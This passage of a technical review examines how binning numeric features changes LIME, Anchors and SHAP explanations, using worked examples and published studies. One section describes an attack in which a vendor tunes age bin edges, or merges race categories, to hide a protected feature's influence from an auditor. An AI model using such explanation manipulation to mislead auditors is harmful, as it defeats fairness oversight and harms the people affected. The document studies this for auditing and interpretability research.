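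Jobson (2022), in *Want robust explanations?*, also observes that inputs near bin edges can get unstable explanations even where the model's predictions are fairly stable. Jobson tried to make LIME more stable by smoothing the model, which meant averaging its predictions over 100 slightly altered copies of each input. Jobson measured instability as the largest change in the coefficients per unit of distance between an input and any other, averaged over the dataset. For a random forest trained on Boston house prices, smoothing lowered this from 2.78 to 2.60, or about 6%. Smoothing can't remove the jumps caused by bin edges, because they occur even in explanations of a linear model, which is already perfectly smooth.

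The weight's sign can also reverse for the same input. Suppose a model scores the ten applicants from the first example, and its score rises by one point for every thousand of income. The explained applicant earns 60. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that LIME draws values uniformly within each bin, as the R version does.

With two bins, the edge is at 40. The applicant's bin runs from 40 to 300 and has a midpoint of 170, compared with 30 for the lower bin, so the coefficient on "income above 40" is the difference, 140. With four bins, the applicant's bin runs from 40 to 75 and has a midpoint of 57.5. The other three midpoints are 24.5, 34.5 and 187.5, which average 82.2, so the coefficient on "income between 40 and 75" is −24.7.

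With two bins, the explanation presents the applicant's income of 60 as a strength, because it compares the upper half of incomes with the lower half. With four bins, it presents the same income as a weakness, because it compares the applicant's quarter with a group that includes the highest earners. The sign changes because 60 is above the median income but below the mean, which a few high earners raise to 74.4. The normal distributions in the Python version change the size of both coefficients but not their signs.

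For nonlinear models, the bandwidth can also erase or reverse a feature's weight. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a kernel model of wine data at a range of bandwidths, and at least one coefficient changed sign. Very small bandwidths push all coefficients towards zero, so Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide bandwidths and consider the default satisfactory.

### Weight from a distant bump

Although LIME's explanations are meant to be local, a feature can get a large coefficient at an input where the model's output is flat if the output has a bump elsewhere in the same bin.

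Suppose a model has two features, each cut into quartile bins, and outputs 1 when both features are in their third bin and 0 otherwise. LIME is used to explain an input whose first feature is in the third bin and whose second is in the first. The model outputs 0 in that input's cell and in every neighbouring cell. But when LIME compares bins on the first feature, a quarter of the test inputs in the third bin get an output of 1, because their second feature is also in its third bin. None of the test inputs in the other bins do. The coefficient on the first feature is therefore 0.25, the same as for an input with both features in their third bin.

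| Position of the explained input | Coefficient on feature 1 | Coefficient on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On the bump | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| In line with the bump on feature 1 only | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| In line with the bump on neither feature | −0.08 | −0.08 |

These figures assume a wide bandwidth. With the default bandwidth for two features, the coefficient on feature 1 is 0.34 for the input on the bump and 0.22 for the input that is in line with the bump but not on it. The weighting reduces the artefact by about a third however far away the bump is, because it depends only on the number of mismatched bins.

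The number of bins determines how many inputs the bump affects. With two bins per feature, the bump lies in the upper bin on both features, and every input in the upper half of feature 1 gets a coefficient of 0.125 on that feature. This includes inputs in the top quarter, whose feature 1 values put them outside the bump. With four bins, the inputs in the top quarter get −0.08 instead.

Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on a function with a single bump and explained three inputs, one near the bump and two far from it but aligned with it on the first feature. The first feature's coefficient was high for all three. They got similar artefacts with a Gaussian kernel and ten bins per feature. They note that such alignments are less common when there are many features, and they suspect that local ups and downs outweigh the effect in complicated models. Their experiments on alignment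 used only two features, so they don't show how often the effect misleads people in practice. As a possible remedy, they suggest a distance measure that depends on more than whether bins match.

### What LIME loses by merging the other bins

Cancellation and sign reversal both happen because LIME groups the bins below the input's bin together with the bins above it. In the linear example with five bins, the lower bins reduce the group's average by exactly as much as the upper bins raise it.

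Merging can also hide the difference between models that treat high incomes in opposite ways. Suppose an applicant earns 60 and the edges are again 29, 40 and 75. One model approves everyone above 40. Another approves only people below 29 or between 40 and 75. In both, the average output is 1 in the applicant's bin and 1/3 across the other three, so the coefficient on "income between 40 and 75" is 2/3. The applicant can't tell from the coefficient whether a rise to 80 would leave the approval in place, as under the first model, or lead to a rejection, as under the second.

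Sokol and Flach make the same objection to explainers that fit linear surrogates to same-bin marks. Even if the bins follow the model's decision boundary closely, they argue, the surrogate can lose that detail when the boundary runs between merged cells. They support this with a least-squares calculation for two features. The test inputs that match on the first feature form a strip through the explained cell, and those that match on the second form another. For a surrogate without an intercept (a constant term), the coefficients depend on only two things:

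- the average output in each strip
- the share of each strip's test inputs that lie in the explained cell

The second item affects the coefficients even though it has nothing to do with the model. In one of Sokol and Flach's examples, the explained cell holds 4 of the 8 test inputs in the first strip and 4 of the 12 in the second. If the average output is 0.6 in both strips, least squares gives coefficients of 0.36 and 0.48. The features look unequally important only because the test inputs are unevenly spread. Sokol and Flach warn that someone could manipulate explanations by choosing where to place test inputs.

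The default version of LIME mostly avoids this problem because it fits an intercept, draws the features independently and picks each bin equally often. The number of test inputs in a cell therefore has no systematic effect on the coefficients. An explainer that took its test inputs from real, correlated data would be more affected.

Sokol and Flach also conclude that cutting a feature into more than three bins brings no benefit, since only the edges around the explained value matter much. This holds if those edges and the test inputs stay fixed. With evenly spaced percentiles, however, changing the number of bins, *p*, always moves at least one of those edges, because each bin holds 1/*p* of the rows. Sokol and Flach propose decision trees as an alternative surrogate, partly because a tree can distinguish between the other bins.

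### What LIME's bins still guarantee

Gruber found that LIME's coefficients were less stable with binning than with other ways of drawing values, but still considers binning's readability an advantage. Binning can also help the surrogate fit the model better. When Patel turned LIME's default binning back on, the surrogate's median R² on a random forest rose from 0.545 to about 0.62.

Two inputs in the same cell get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, because LIME uses the explained input only to find its bins. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a model of wine data by explaining several inputs from the same cell, and they couldn't distinguish the results. But the surrogate predicts a single value for the whole cell, so it can't match the model at every input there unless the model's output is constant across the cell. For users who think the exact value matters, Garreau and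 von Luxburg suggest using more bins or turning binning off.

For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is also proportional to the model's slope on that feature. The factor that multiplies the slope depends only on the bins and which bin contains the input. If one linear model has twice the slope of another on a feature, its coefficient is twice as large for the same input and bins, unless the factor is zero. It is therefore reasonable to compare two linear models on one feature. Comparing two features in one explanation is less reliable because each feature has its own factor. In the example with slopes of 100 and 1, the factor for the steeper feature was zero.

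Small changes to a model have a limited effect on its explanation. With ten features and quartile bins, the list of coefficients can change by at most about 14 times the largest change in the model's output, according to Garreau and von Luxburg's bound. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so the coefficients for a random forest are the average of those for its trees.

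A feature that the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this for any bounded model and any number of bins. It holds because the other features vary in the same way inside and outside the input's bin, which makes the two averages equal. They confirmed it with a model that ignored the last six features of the wine data, all of which got coefficients of about zero. However, a coefficient near zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. In their experiment with five bins, the linear model used all ten features, but all their coefficients were near zero.

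## How does the number of features change which conditions appear?

"Number of features" can mean three things. A bank's table may have 30 columns, its model may use five of them, and an explanation may show at most two. The explainer normally varies all 30 columns because it has no information about which ones the model uses. All three numbers can affect which conditions appear in the explanation, even if the bins stay the same.

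### Edge errors compound in longer rules

If a model predicts "yes" only when several features pass their thresholds, a precise rule needs a condition for each of them. Suppose every bin edge falls slightly short of the model's threshold, so that 97% of the inputs satisfying each condition are past the threshold on that feature. If the model depends on one feature, the rule has a precision of 0.97, which meets a requirement of 0.95. If it depends on two independent features, the rule's precision is 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.941, which is too low.

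| Conditions needed | Precision if each is 97% pure | Purity each needs for 0.95 | Bins that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.950 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.975 | 77 |
| 5 | 0.859 | 0.990 | 194 |
| 10 | 0.737 | 0.995 | 389 |

The last column gives the number of percentile bins needed to guarantee that an edge falls close enough below each threshold, assuming about half the rows lie above it. Doubling the number of conditions roughly doubles the number of bins needed.

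These figures describe inputs that are just past the model's threshold on every feature, where badly placed bin edges matter most. The more features a prediction depends on, the more likely at least one value is to fall between the threshold and the next edge.

If the "or" in the earlier A-or-B example becomes "and", the model outputs "yes" when A is above 50 and B is above 60. The input is still A = 55 and B = 65, both features are uniform between 0 and 100, and 20% of all inputs get a "yes".

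| Bins | Best condition on A alone | Best condition on B alone | Best rule using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | above 50 (precision 0.4) | above 50 (0.4) | A above 50 and B above 50 (0.8) |
| 5 | above 40 (0.33) | above 60 (0.5) | A above 40 and B above 60 (0.83) |
| 10 | above 50 (0.4) | above 60 (0.5) | A above 50 and B above 60 (1) |

With four or five bins, no rule reaches 0.95 because each binning has an edge at only one of the model's two thresholds. Ten bins have edges at both, and the search finds the model's own rule.

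If the explanation may contain only one condition, the condition on B scores higher with five bins, by 0.5 to 0.33. With four bins the two conditions tie, and sampling noise would decide which one appears. The model depends equally on A and B in both cases. A reader shown only "B above 60" could miss that an A of 50 or less always leads to a "no", although the low precision is a sign that something is missing.

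Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* that an explanation's precision can fall when it gains a feature. This happens in the A-or-B model when the input is A = 45 and B = 62. With quartile bins, "B above 50" has a precision of 0.9. Adding the true condition "A at most 50" lowers the precision to 0.8 because it removes the inputs that got a "yes" through A.

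A length limit has a milder effect on LIME. LIME draws the features independently and weights each sample by a product of one factor per feature, so leaving one feature out of the surrogate doesn't systematically change the coefficients of the others. A shorter list only hides features, but the bins influence which ones it hides. In the earlier linear model with slopes of 100 and 1, a list limited to one feature would show the steep feature if there were four bins and the shallow feature if there were five.

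### Columns the model ignores

A feature that the model never uses can appear in an anchor. Adding a condition on such a feature leaves a rule's true precision unchanged, but the program estimates the longer rule's precision from a different sample. If the shorter rule has a true precision of 0.941 and just fails, one of its extensions may pass by luck, and every extra column gives the search more extensions to try. Alibi's fallback to the highest estimate can also select a useless condition by luck. In the A-and-B example with four bins, any number of useless extensions tie at a true precision of 0.8.

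*A Sea of Words* (2022), a study of Anchors on text, found that the word "indie" appeared in four anchors for a model that did not depend on it. The paper attributes this to the default search procedure, because an exhaustive search provably cannot produce such anchors. The experiment involved words instead of binned numbers, but Anchors uses the same kind of sampled search on tables.

Izza and colleagues ran Anchors on decision trees for seven tabular datasets, explaining up to 500 predictions in each. A decision tree makes each prediction by following one path of tests, so they could check whether an anchor's features were on that path. When Anchors used the training data, the average share of an anchor's features that were off the path ranged from 27% on the Adult census dataset to 81% on the texture dataset. Anchors for texture had 16.5 features on average, compared with 5.4 for explanations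 from an exact method that guaranteed 95% precision when all feature combinations are equally likely.

The tree may still use an off-path feature on other branches. The comparison also favours the exact method, which optimised the same kind of precision that the study measured. The figures show that Anchors often includes unnecessary features, but not how much of this is due to binning, because Izza and colleagues didn't vary the bins.

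### How unused columns can flip a LIME weight

LIME gives unused features a coefficient of zero on average, but they can still change the coefficients of features that the model uses. Each added feature widens the default bandwidth, which reduces the penalty for each mismatched bin. In Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis, the square of this bandwidth is 0.75 times the number of features.

The following example is derived from their Proposition 6, not from an experiment. A model uses two features, each with four bins, and the explained input is in cell (1,1), the first bin on both features. The model outputs 1 in cell (1,2), 2.5 in cell (2,1) and 0 everywhere else.

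Let *w* be the factor by which LIME multiplies a test input's weight for each mismatched feature. With *d* features in the table, *w* = exp(−1/(1.5*d*)). Proposition 6 gives the coefficients for a model that outputs 1 in one cell and 0 elsewhere:

- If that cell is (1,2), feature 1's coefficient is *w*/(1 + 3*w*).
- If that cell is (2,1), feature 1's coefficient is −(1/3)/(1 + 3*w*).

Adding these, with the second multiplied by 2.5, gives feature 1's coefficient in the example:

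β₁ = (*w* − 2.5/3)/(1 + 3*w*)

It is positive only if *w* is above 0.833. Unused features cancel out of the rest of the formula, so they matter only through *w*.

| Features in the table | *w* | Coefficient on feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.717 | −0.037 |
| 3 | 0.801 | −0.010 |
| 4 | 0.846 | +0.004 |
| 10 | 0.936 | +0.027 |

Adding eight columns that the model ignores therefore turns a negative coefficient into a positive one, even though the model, the input and the bins on the two features it uses stay the same. With the slightly narrower bandwidth in LIME's documentation, the coefficient goes from −0.066 to +0.022.

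In this example, going from two features to ten reverses the sign of feature 1's coefficient only if the output in cell (2,1) is between about 2.15 and 2.81. The coefficient is also small compared with feature 2's, which is 0.46 with two features and 0.53 with ten. By a rough calculation, its standard error with LIME's default 5,000 test inputs is about 0.02, so a single run could give the wrong sign in either case. The reversal would be clear only in the average over many runs.

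It also requires a model in which features interact. If the output is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, the bandwidth cancels out as it does for linear models, and unused columns have no systematic effect. This may be why the problem did not appear in Garreau and von Luxburg's tests on linear models.

### A million cells, and correlated features

With four bins per feature, two features form 16 cells and ten form about a million (4¹⁰). When there are two features, about 312 of LIME's 5,000 test inputs fall in the same cell as the explained input. With ten, only about one run in 210 has any test input in that cell. Even after weighting, the average test input is in a different bin from the explained input on 7.4 of the ten features.

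The individual coefficients can still be estimated well, because each compares one bin of a single feature with that feature's other bins, and about 1,250 test inputs fall in that bin. But those inputs vary widely on all the other features. With many features, a coefficient measures the average effect of a bin across the whole table and gives little information about how the model behaves near the explained input.

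Correlation makes this worse, since most cells may then contain no real data. Suppose a person's age and years of work experience always fall in the same bin. Real rows then occupy only four of the 16 cells, but LIME draws each feature independently, so three quarters of its test inputs fall in the other 12. With three such features, 94% of the test inputs fall in cells without real rows.

If the two features in the sign example were related in this way, cells (1,2) and (2,1) would contain no real rows, and the model would output 0 for everyone in the data. LIME would still give feature 2 a coefficient of 0.46, based entirely on combinations that never occur.

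Correlated features can also lengthen anchors. Suppose A and B are always equal in the data, and the model outputs "yes" if their sum is above 100. Among real rows, "A above 50" guarantees a "yes". But Anchors fixes only A and takes B from a random row, so it estimates a precision of 0.75 and has to add "B above 50". Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, criticise Anchors for using more variables than needed and for testing rules on a distribution that differs from the data's, which is why it adds the unneeded condition on B in this example.

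This sampling helps when the model uses only A. Because B is a copy of A, "B above 50" would look perfectly precise among real rows. It fails when Anchors varies A separately, so B stays out of the rule.

Few rows satisfy every condition in a long rule, so Alibi often can't copy values for all the rule's features from a single row. In a table of 1,000 rows, a rule that requires particular quartile bins on five independent features matches about one row.

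The number of cells also limits what we can learn directly from the data. In *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2023) cut every numeric feature at its median and searched for short formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". When a cell contains few rows, the best formula looks more accurate than it is. If the true split in a cell is 70 to 30, the best possible prediction is wrong 30% of the time, but with only two rows in the cell, the prediction that best fits those rows has an average apparent error of 21%.

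They proved a bound on this bias for the whole table. With three median-cut features, which form eight cells, 1,000 rows are enough to keep the expected bias below 0.045. The required number of rows grows in proportion to the number of cells, so ten median-cut features need about 128,000 rows for the same guarantee. Under the same bound, ten features with quartile bins need about 131 million rows.

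### Experiments with few and many features

There is little direct evidence on how the number of features changes which conditions appear. None of the experiments described here runs Anchors or LIME on one nonlinear model with percentile bins while adding or removing features. The closest work fits formulas to the labels in a dataset, not to a model's predictions.

In *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024) built classifiers from one to ten features on 12 datasets, again cutting numeric features at the median. For each number of features, they used standard statistical tests to select promising features, then computed the formula with the fewest errors on the training data. Accuracy on separate validation data stopped improving, or began to fall, well before ten features. The final classifiers used fewer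 than four features on average for eight of the datasets. For a bank marketing dataset with 51 features, the average was 1.3.

These numbers depend partly on a deliberate preference for short formulas, since the method chose the smallest number of features that gave an accuracy within one percentage point of the best. They show that a few coarse conditions can often predict labels well, but a complex model trained on the same data may also use other features.

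The same paper derives how many rows guarantee a classifier close to the best possible one for its features. Each extra feature roughly quadruples that number. For three features, a 5-point margin and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 378,000 rows. The paper prints 18,887, which results from dividing by 0.05 instead of 0.05 squared.

Several different formulas can fit binned data about equally well. For a breast cancer dataset, the 2023 study by Jaakkola and colleagues found a median-cut formula that used clump thickness, bare nuclei, cell size in one tissue layer and uniformity of cell shape, and was right in 95.3% of test cases. One from the 2024 feature-selection study used only uniformity of cell size, bare nuclei and bland chromatin, and was right in 94.1%. Only bare nuclei appears in both. The studies used different searches and data splits, so the number of features isn't the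 only possible reason the formulas differ.

Extra features can also make up for a badly placed bin edge. Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024), in *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions*, compared median cuts with thresholds that the search could choose freely. With free thresholds, the average formula length on the breast cancer data, counting features and connectives, fell from 8.8 to 6.5. In the printed examples, the median formula has five features and the free-threshold formula has three. However, the average length rose slightly on two of the seven datasets. Some searches with free thresholds also reached the 72-hour time limit before trying longer formulas, which could explain part of the difference.

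To explain a black-box model that accepts binned inputs, Jaakkola and colleagues suggest in the 2023 paper running it once on every combination of feature values, then searching for a short formula that reproduces its decisions. The breast cancer data has nine features, each cut at the median, so this would take 512 runs. Their credit data has 68 yes-or-no features and would take about 3 × 10²⁰ runs, so anyone explaining a model with that many features would have to use a sample of the combinations.

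## How far do explanations move when only the binning changes?

Two studies measure the effect of binning on real data. Both bin people's ages before the model receives them and then measure SHAP attributions, and one also measures LIME coefficients. Neither tests anchor rules or bins used only inside the explainer. Because the model receives the binned ages, its predictions can also change, which may account for some of the change in the explanations.

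### Binning age in census data

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) used two datasets from the American Community Survey (ACS), both for Virginia in 2018. ACS Income has 46,144 people and eight features for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. ACS Public Coverage has 25,524 people and 16 features for predicting whether someone has public health insurance. The model was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

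The paper's first example is one person from ACS Income. When the model received exact ages, age had the largest attribution, 0.99. After age was cut into 12 equal-width bins and each age was replaced with the median age in its bin, its attribution fell to 0.37 and it dropped from first place to fifth. According to the paper, the model was the same both times and both explanations agreed with its prediction. A later passage gives the first attribution as −0.59, so the change in rank is more certain than the change in size.

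If the bins in this example covered ages 17 to 94, the range the paper uses elsewhere, each was about 6.4 years wide, so the person's age changed by at most about six years.

Hwang and colleagues explain such drops with an invented loan applicant, Ann, who is 30. Her age is low and rare in the lender's data, but "under 50" is typical. If age is split into only two bins at 50, most of the values SHAP draws from the reference data to replace Ann's are the same as hers. The replacement therefore usually leaves the model's output unchanged, and age gets a small attribution.

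In their main experiment, Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each binning and explained its predictions on data binned in the same way. As the number of bins grew, age's average attribution rose, and age ranked first for a larger share of people. They looked closely at equal-width and percentile binning with 5 and 10 bins. Age sometimes moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. When age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places.

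The changes were uneven across the population. With equal-width bins, explanations changed most for people in the third bin. The changes also depended on whether the model's prediction was correct. Among people whom the model wrongly placed below $50,000 and for whom age had ranked first, using four or seven bins moved age to fifth place or lower for a large share. Someone who wanted age to look unimportant in these cases could therefore choose four or seven bins.

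### An attack that tunes the bin edges

Hwang and colleagues turned the choice of bins into a deliberate attack. In their scenario, a vendor has built a model that uses a protected feature, such as age, and wants to hide this from an auditor. The auditor receives the prepared data, can query the model, and runs SHAP to see how often age ranks high. The vendor is free to choose the bins because the auditor can't redo the data preparation.

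The vendor looks for the bin edges that push age as far down the ranking as possible. Each attempt is slow because the vendor must run SHAP on many predictions to find age's average rank. The attack therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method that chooses which edges to try next from a statistical estimate of how the result depends on them. Hwang and colleagues ran 300 steps of this search, with all edges between 17 and 94, and averaged the results over five splits of the data.

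The search was limited to bins that gave fidelity at least as high as the same number of equal-width bins. Fidelity is the share of people whose attributions still add up to the outcome the model originally predicted.

| Number of age bins | Fidelity on ACS Income (%) | Fidelity on ACS Public Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.60 | 94.38 |
| 3 | 91.37 | 95.99 |
| 4 | 92.39 | 96.95 |
| 5 | 93.15 | 96.85 |
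| 6 | 94.67 | 97.25 |
| 7 | 94.59 | 97.43 |

Age generally ranked lower with the tuned edges than with exact ages, and in most cases lower than with equal-width bins. The advantage of tuning shrank as the number of bins grew. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of tuning many edges at once. Another likely reason is that narrow bins keep every age close to its true value, which leaves the vendor less room for distortion.

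Fidelity mostly tracks the model's predictions rather than the honesty of the explanation. SHAP attributions plus the baseline add up to the model's output, so if the outcome reconstructed from them differs from the frozen model's original outcome, binning has changed the predicted class. On this reading, a fidelity of 88.6% means that about 11% of people got a different prediction. The paper describes reconstructing the outcome from the sign of the summed attributions, and if that sum leaves out the baseline, fidelity only approximates the share of unchanged predictions. In either case, the limit on fidelity doesn't restrict how far age's attribution can fall for people whose reconstructed outcome still matches, and the vendor hides age's influence in their explanations.

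Race has no numeric scale to cut, so the attack merges categories instead. On ACS Public Coverage, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, with a fidelity of 98%. Merging categories works similarly to percentile binning, since the model can no longer distinguish between people it might have treated differently.

### Was the attacked model retrained?

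The paper contradicts itself on whether the vendor retrains the model after binning. In the experimental setup, the attacked model was trained on exact ages and then kept fixed, and only the explainer's input changed. In the formal description of the attack, binning comes before training, and the model "will always be trained on data with the transformed feature".

The frozen version is more likely. According to the paper's list of contributions, the attack needs no retraining. The paper also justifies the fidelity limit as a way to stay faithful to the original model, which would make little sense if the vendor had replaced that model. Patel reads the attack the same way, but the formal description is explicit enough to leave the question open.

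If the vendor retrains, the new model never receives exact ages and may really depend less on age, so a low attribution could describe it correctly. The attack conceals how a working model uses age only if the vendor keeps the model frozen and goes on using it with exact ages, because the auditor then gets explanations of predictions that the vendor doesn't make.

### Re-run noise as a yardstick

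Hwang and colleagues didn't measure how much their explanations would have changed without any binning. KernelSHAP and LIME rely on random samples, so a second run on the same input gives slightly different numbers. Anchors can also give a different rule on a second run. Patel's experiment uses this variation between runs as its baseline.

Patel's frozen forest had 200 trees and 12 input features. Patel explained its predictions for the same 120 people using exact ages and six ways of binning them (3, 5 or 10 bins, with equal-width or percentile edges). Patel ran KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times for each person and binning. A fingerprint of every split and leaf value confirmed afterwards that the forest hadn't changed.

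To measure the noise, Patel compared runs on exact ages with each other. The typical change in age's attribution between these runs was 0.00036 for KernelSHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. The table gives the median change caused by binning as a multiple of these figures.

| Bins on age | SHAP change | SHAP change ÷ noise | LIME change ÷ noise | Predicted classes that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equal-width | 0.0215 | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
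| 5 equal-width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10 equal-width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3 percentile | 0.0062 | 17 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5 percentile | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10 percentile | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

SHAP's attribution for age moved by more than its noise under all six binnings. LIME's did so only with three bins and, narrowly, with percentile bins. When Patel measured age's share of the total attribution instead of its raw attribution, LIME's change with percentile bins also fell below the noise, leaving only the three-bin case.

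With only three bins, equal-width bins moved SHAP's attribution about three and a half times as far as percentile bins did, even though both shifted people's ages by 6.4 years on average. One possible reason is that the lowest equal-width bin gave everyone from 17 to 41 the same age, although earnings tend to rise quickly over those years.

Binning can affect LIME even when the ratio is below 1. Patel used the same random seed for the runs with binned and exact ages, which cancels much of the noise, while the noise figure comes from runs with different seeds. Ten equal-width bins therefore had a real but tiny effect, about a sixteenth of the effect of changing the seed. Anyone who runs LIME once before binning and once after, with different seeds, couldn't tell the effect of binning from the effect of the seed.

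The multiples for SHAP need similar care because they depend on how small the noise is. The largest, 59, is a change of only 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, gave identical results in ten runs on one input. The noise there was zero, so any change would give an infinite multiple.

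The noise may also be larger than Patel's figure. Patel describes drawing new groups of features for each run, but not new reference rows, and used only 40 reference rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, drew new reference rows for every run and compared the changes with a benchmark that spreads attribution over the features at random. For a neural network on ACS Income, up to 32% of the comparisons between runs exceeded the benchmark with 25 reference rows, but less than 1% did with 50. Forests may behave differently, but 40 rows is few enough that the choice of rows can matter.

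### What accuracy and fit scores miss

Binning age barely affected the forest's performance. Patel measured performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. The ROC-AUC was 0.914 with exact ages and at least 0.9097 with binned ages.

The explanations changed for far more people than the predictions did. Patel called a change large if it exceeded 95% of the changes seen in re-runs. Depending on the binning, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in SHAP's attribution for age while their predicted class stayed the same. For LIME, the figure was 55% with three equal-width bins and 0% with every other binning. A team that checked only the model's accuracy after binning would miss these changes.

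LIME's fit score didn't reflect the change either. The median R² was between 0.543 and 0.545 for exact ages and all six binnings, including the one that moved LIME's age coefficient to three times its noise. Surrogates with different coefficients can account for the same share of the variation in the model's output. For KernelSHAP, the usual check is whether the attributions add up to the right total. They did almost exactly in every explanation, but Patel notes that the method guarantees this with the settings used, so the check is not evidence of stability.

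### A different input and different reference data

Patel's main objection applies to the whole design, including Patel's own experiment. Patel proved that, for KernelSHAP, binning a frozen model's input gives exactly the same result as explaining a different person against different reference data.

The proof follows from how KernelSHAP builds its test inputs. Each one takes some features from the explained person and the rest from a row of the reference data, so its age comes from one or the other. It makes no difference whether the age is binned after the two are combined or whether both ages are binned beforehand. Let *f* be the frozen model, *x* the person, *B* the reference data and *q* the step that replaces an age with its bin's midpoint. Then

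KernelSHAP(*f* after *q*, *x*, *B*) = KernelSHAP(*f*, *q*(*x*), *q*(*B*))

On the left, binning is part of the model, and the person and the reference data keep their exact ages. On the right, the model is unchanged and everyone's age is binned beforehand. Patel calculated both sides for 12 people under two binnings and found no difference between them.

The ten loan applicants from the first example show how much the choice of bins can change an explanation. Suppose again that a model's score rises by one point for every thousand of income, so SHAP's attribution for income is the applicant's income, in thousands, minus the average in the reference data. The applicant whose score we are explaining earns 82 thousand. We divide the incomes into four bins and replace each income with the midpoint of its bin.

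| | Exact incomes | Percentile bins | Equal-width bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income the model receives for the applicant | 82 | 187.5 | 55 |
| Average income in the reference data | 74.4 | 82 | 83 |
| Attribution for income | +7.6 | +105.5 | −28 |

Income looks like an overwhelming advantage with percentile bins but counts against the applicant with equal-width bins. Every attribution in the table is correct for the numbers the model received, but the second column explains the score of someone who earns 187.5, and the third that of someone who earns 55.

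Binning the reference data can change an attribution more than binning the applicant's own value does. For an applicant who earns 60, percentile bins change the income to 57.5, but the attribution goes from −14.4 to −24.5. About three quarters of that change comes from the higher average income in the binned reference data.

The 2026 study by Hwang and colleagues treats the reference data as part of the definition of a SHAP value, so changing the data changes the correct value. A common shortcut is to replace the reference rows with a small set of typical rows found by K-means clustering. On a credit-scoring dataset, this made SHAP very stable from run to run, but in 78% to 90% of comparisons the top three features differed from those found with the full training data. Changing the explained input can be just as disruptive. *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* describes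 large shifts in attributions after small, realistic changes.

The same objection applies to the fall from first to fifth place in the 2025 study, and to the attack if its model was frozen. These results show that a vendor can obtain a convenient explanation by binning, but not that SHAP gives two different explanations of the same prediction. The objection is also consistent with Patel's data, in which people whose predicted probability changed more tended to have larger changes in SHAP's attribution (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.76, depending on the binning).

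LIME has no such equivalence. With its internal binning switched off, as here, LIME samples exact ages and fits a straight line to them, but the binning step makes the model's output jump at each bin edge. Patel also compared the two calculations for LIME, and the coefficients differed by up to 0.016.

This difference may be why LIME responded so weakly. A straight line fitted through a staircase has nearly the same slope as one fitted through the ramp it replaced. Patel offers two other explanations. SHAP's attributions must reflect any change in the model's output, while LIME's surrogate can absorb it in its constant term. LIME's larger noise may also hide a real effect. The experiment can't separate these three explanations, but Patel suggests narrowing LIME's bandwidth until its neighbourhood fits inside one bin. The effect should then appear if the staircase explanation is right. Until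 someone tries this, LIME's small response isn't a reason to trust it more.

### Why the ranking moved in one study and hardly in the other

Patel found that binning ages barely changed the order of the features. The median rank correlation between explanations with exact and with binned ages was never below 0.979, where 1 means an identical order. For the typical person, the top three features were the same under every binning. For LIME, changing the random seed altered the order more (0.944) than binning did. This seems at first to conflict with a feature moving 20 places.

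Much of the gap arises because the studies rank different things. ACS Income has eight features, so no feature can move by more than seven places. A shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts one-hot columns, the separate yes-or-no columns that replace a categorical feature such as occupation. Most of these columns have attributions close to zero, so a feature whose attribution shrinks a little can drop below many of them at once. Patel kept one-hot columns inside the model but ranked 12 whole features, so occupation received one attribution instead of 15.

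Retraining also contributes to the figure of 20, because that experiment trained a new model for each binning. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, retrained models on 20 different splits of shipping records without binning any of the 47 input columns, 43 of which were yes-or-no. For tree-based models, the importance rankings from two retrained versions had an average rank correlation of only 0.76 to 0.79, mainly because columns with almost no importance kept changing rank. The top five columns were much more stable.

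Random variation from retraining is unlikely to be the whole reason. In the 2026 study, retraining a model on ACS Income with a new seed changed its SHAP explanations less than drawing new reference rows did. A model trained on coarse ages may learn to get the missing information from other features. Patel's results hint at this. SHAP's attribution for age changed about twice as much for a second forest, trained on percentile-binned ages and explained for 60 people, as it did for the frozen forest with five percentile bins. Patel reports this only as a contrast because the model and the data changed together.

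The two papers also summarise their results differently, with Hwang and colleagues highlighting the largest shifts and Patel reporting median rank correlations. A rank correlation over 12 features changes little when one feature moves. If age moves two places and the features it passes each shift by one, the correlation is 0.979, which is Patel's lowest median. If age fell from first place to fifth, as it did in the 2025 example, the correlation would still be 0.93. Patel found that with three equal-width bins, SHAP's ranking of age changed by at least one place for 80% of people. The result for the top three features is stronger evidence of stability, because a fall from first to fifth would have changed it.

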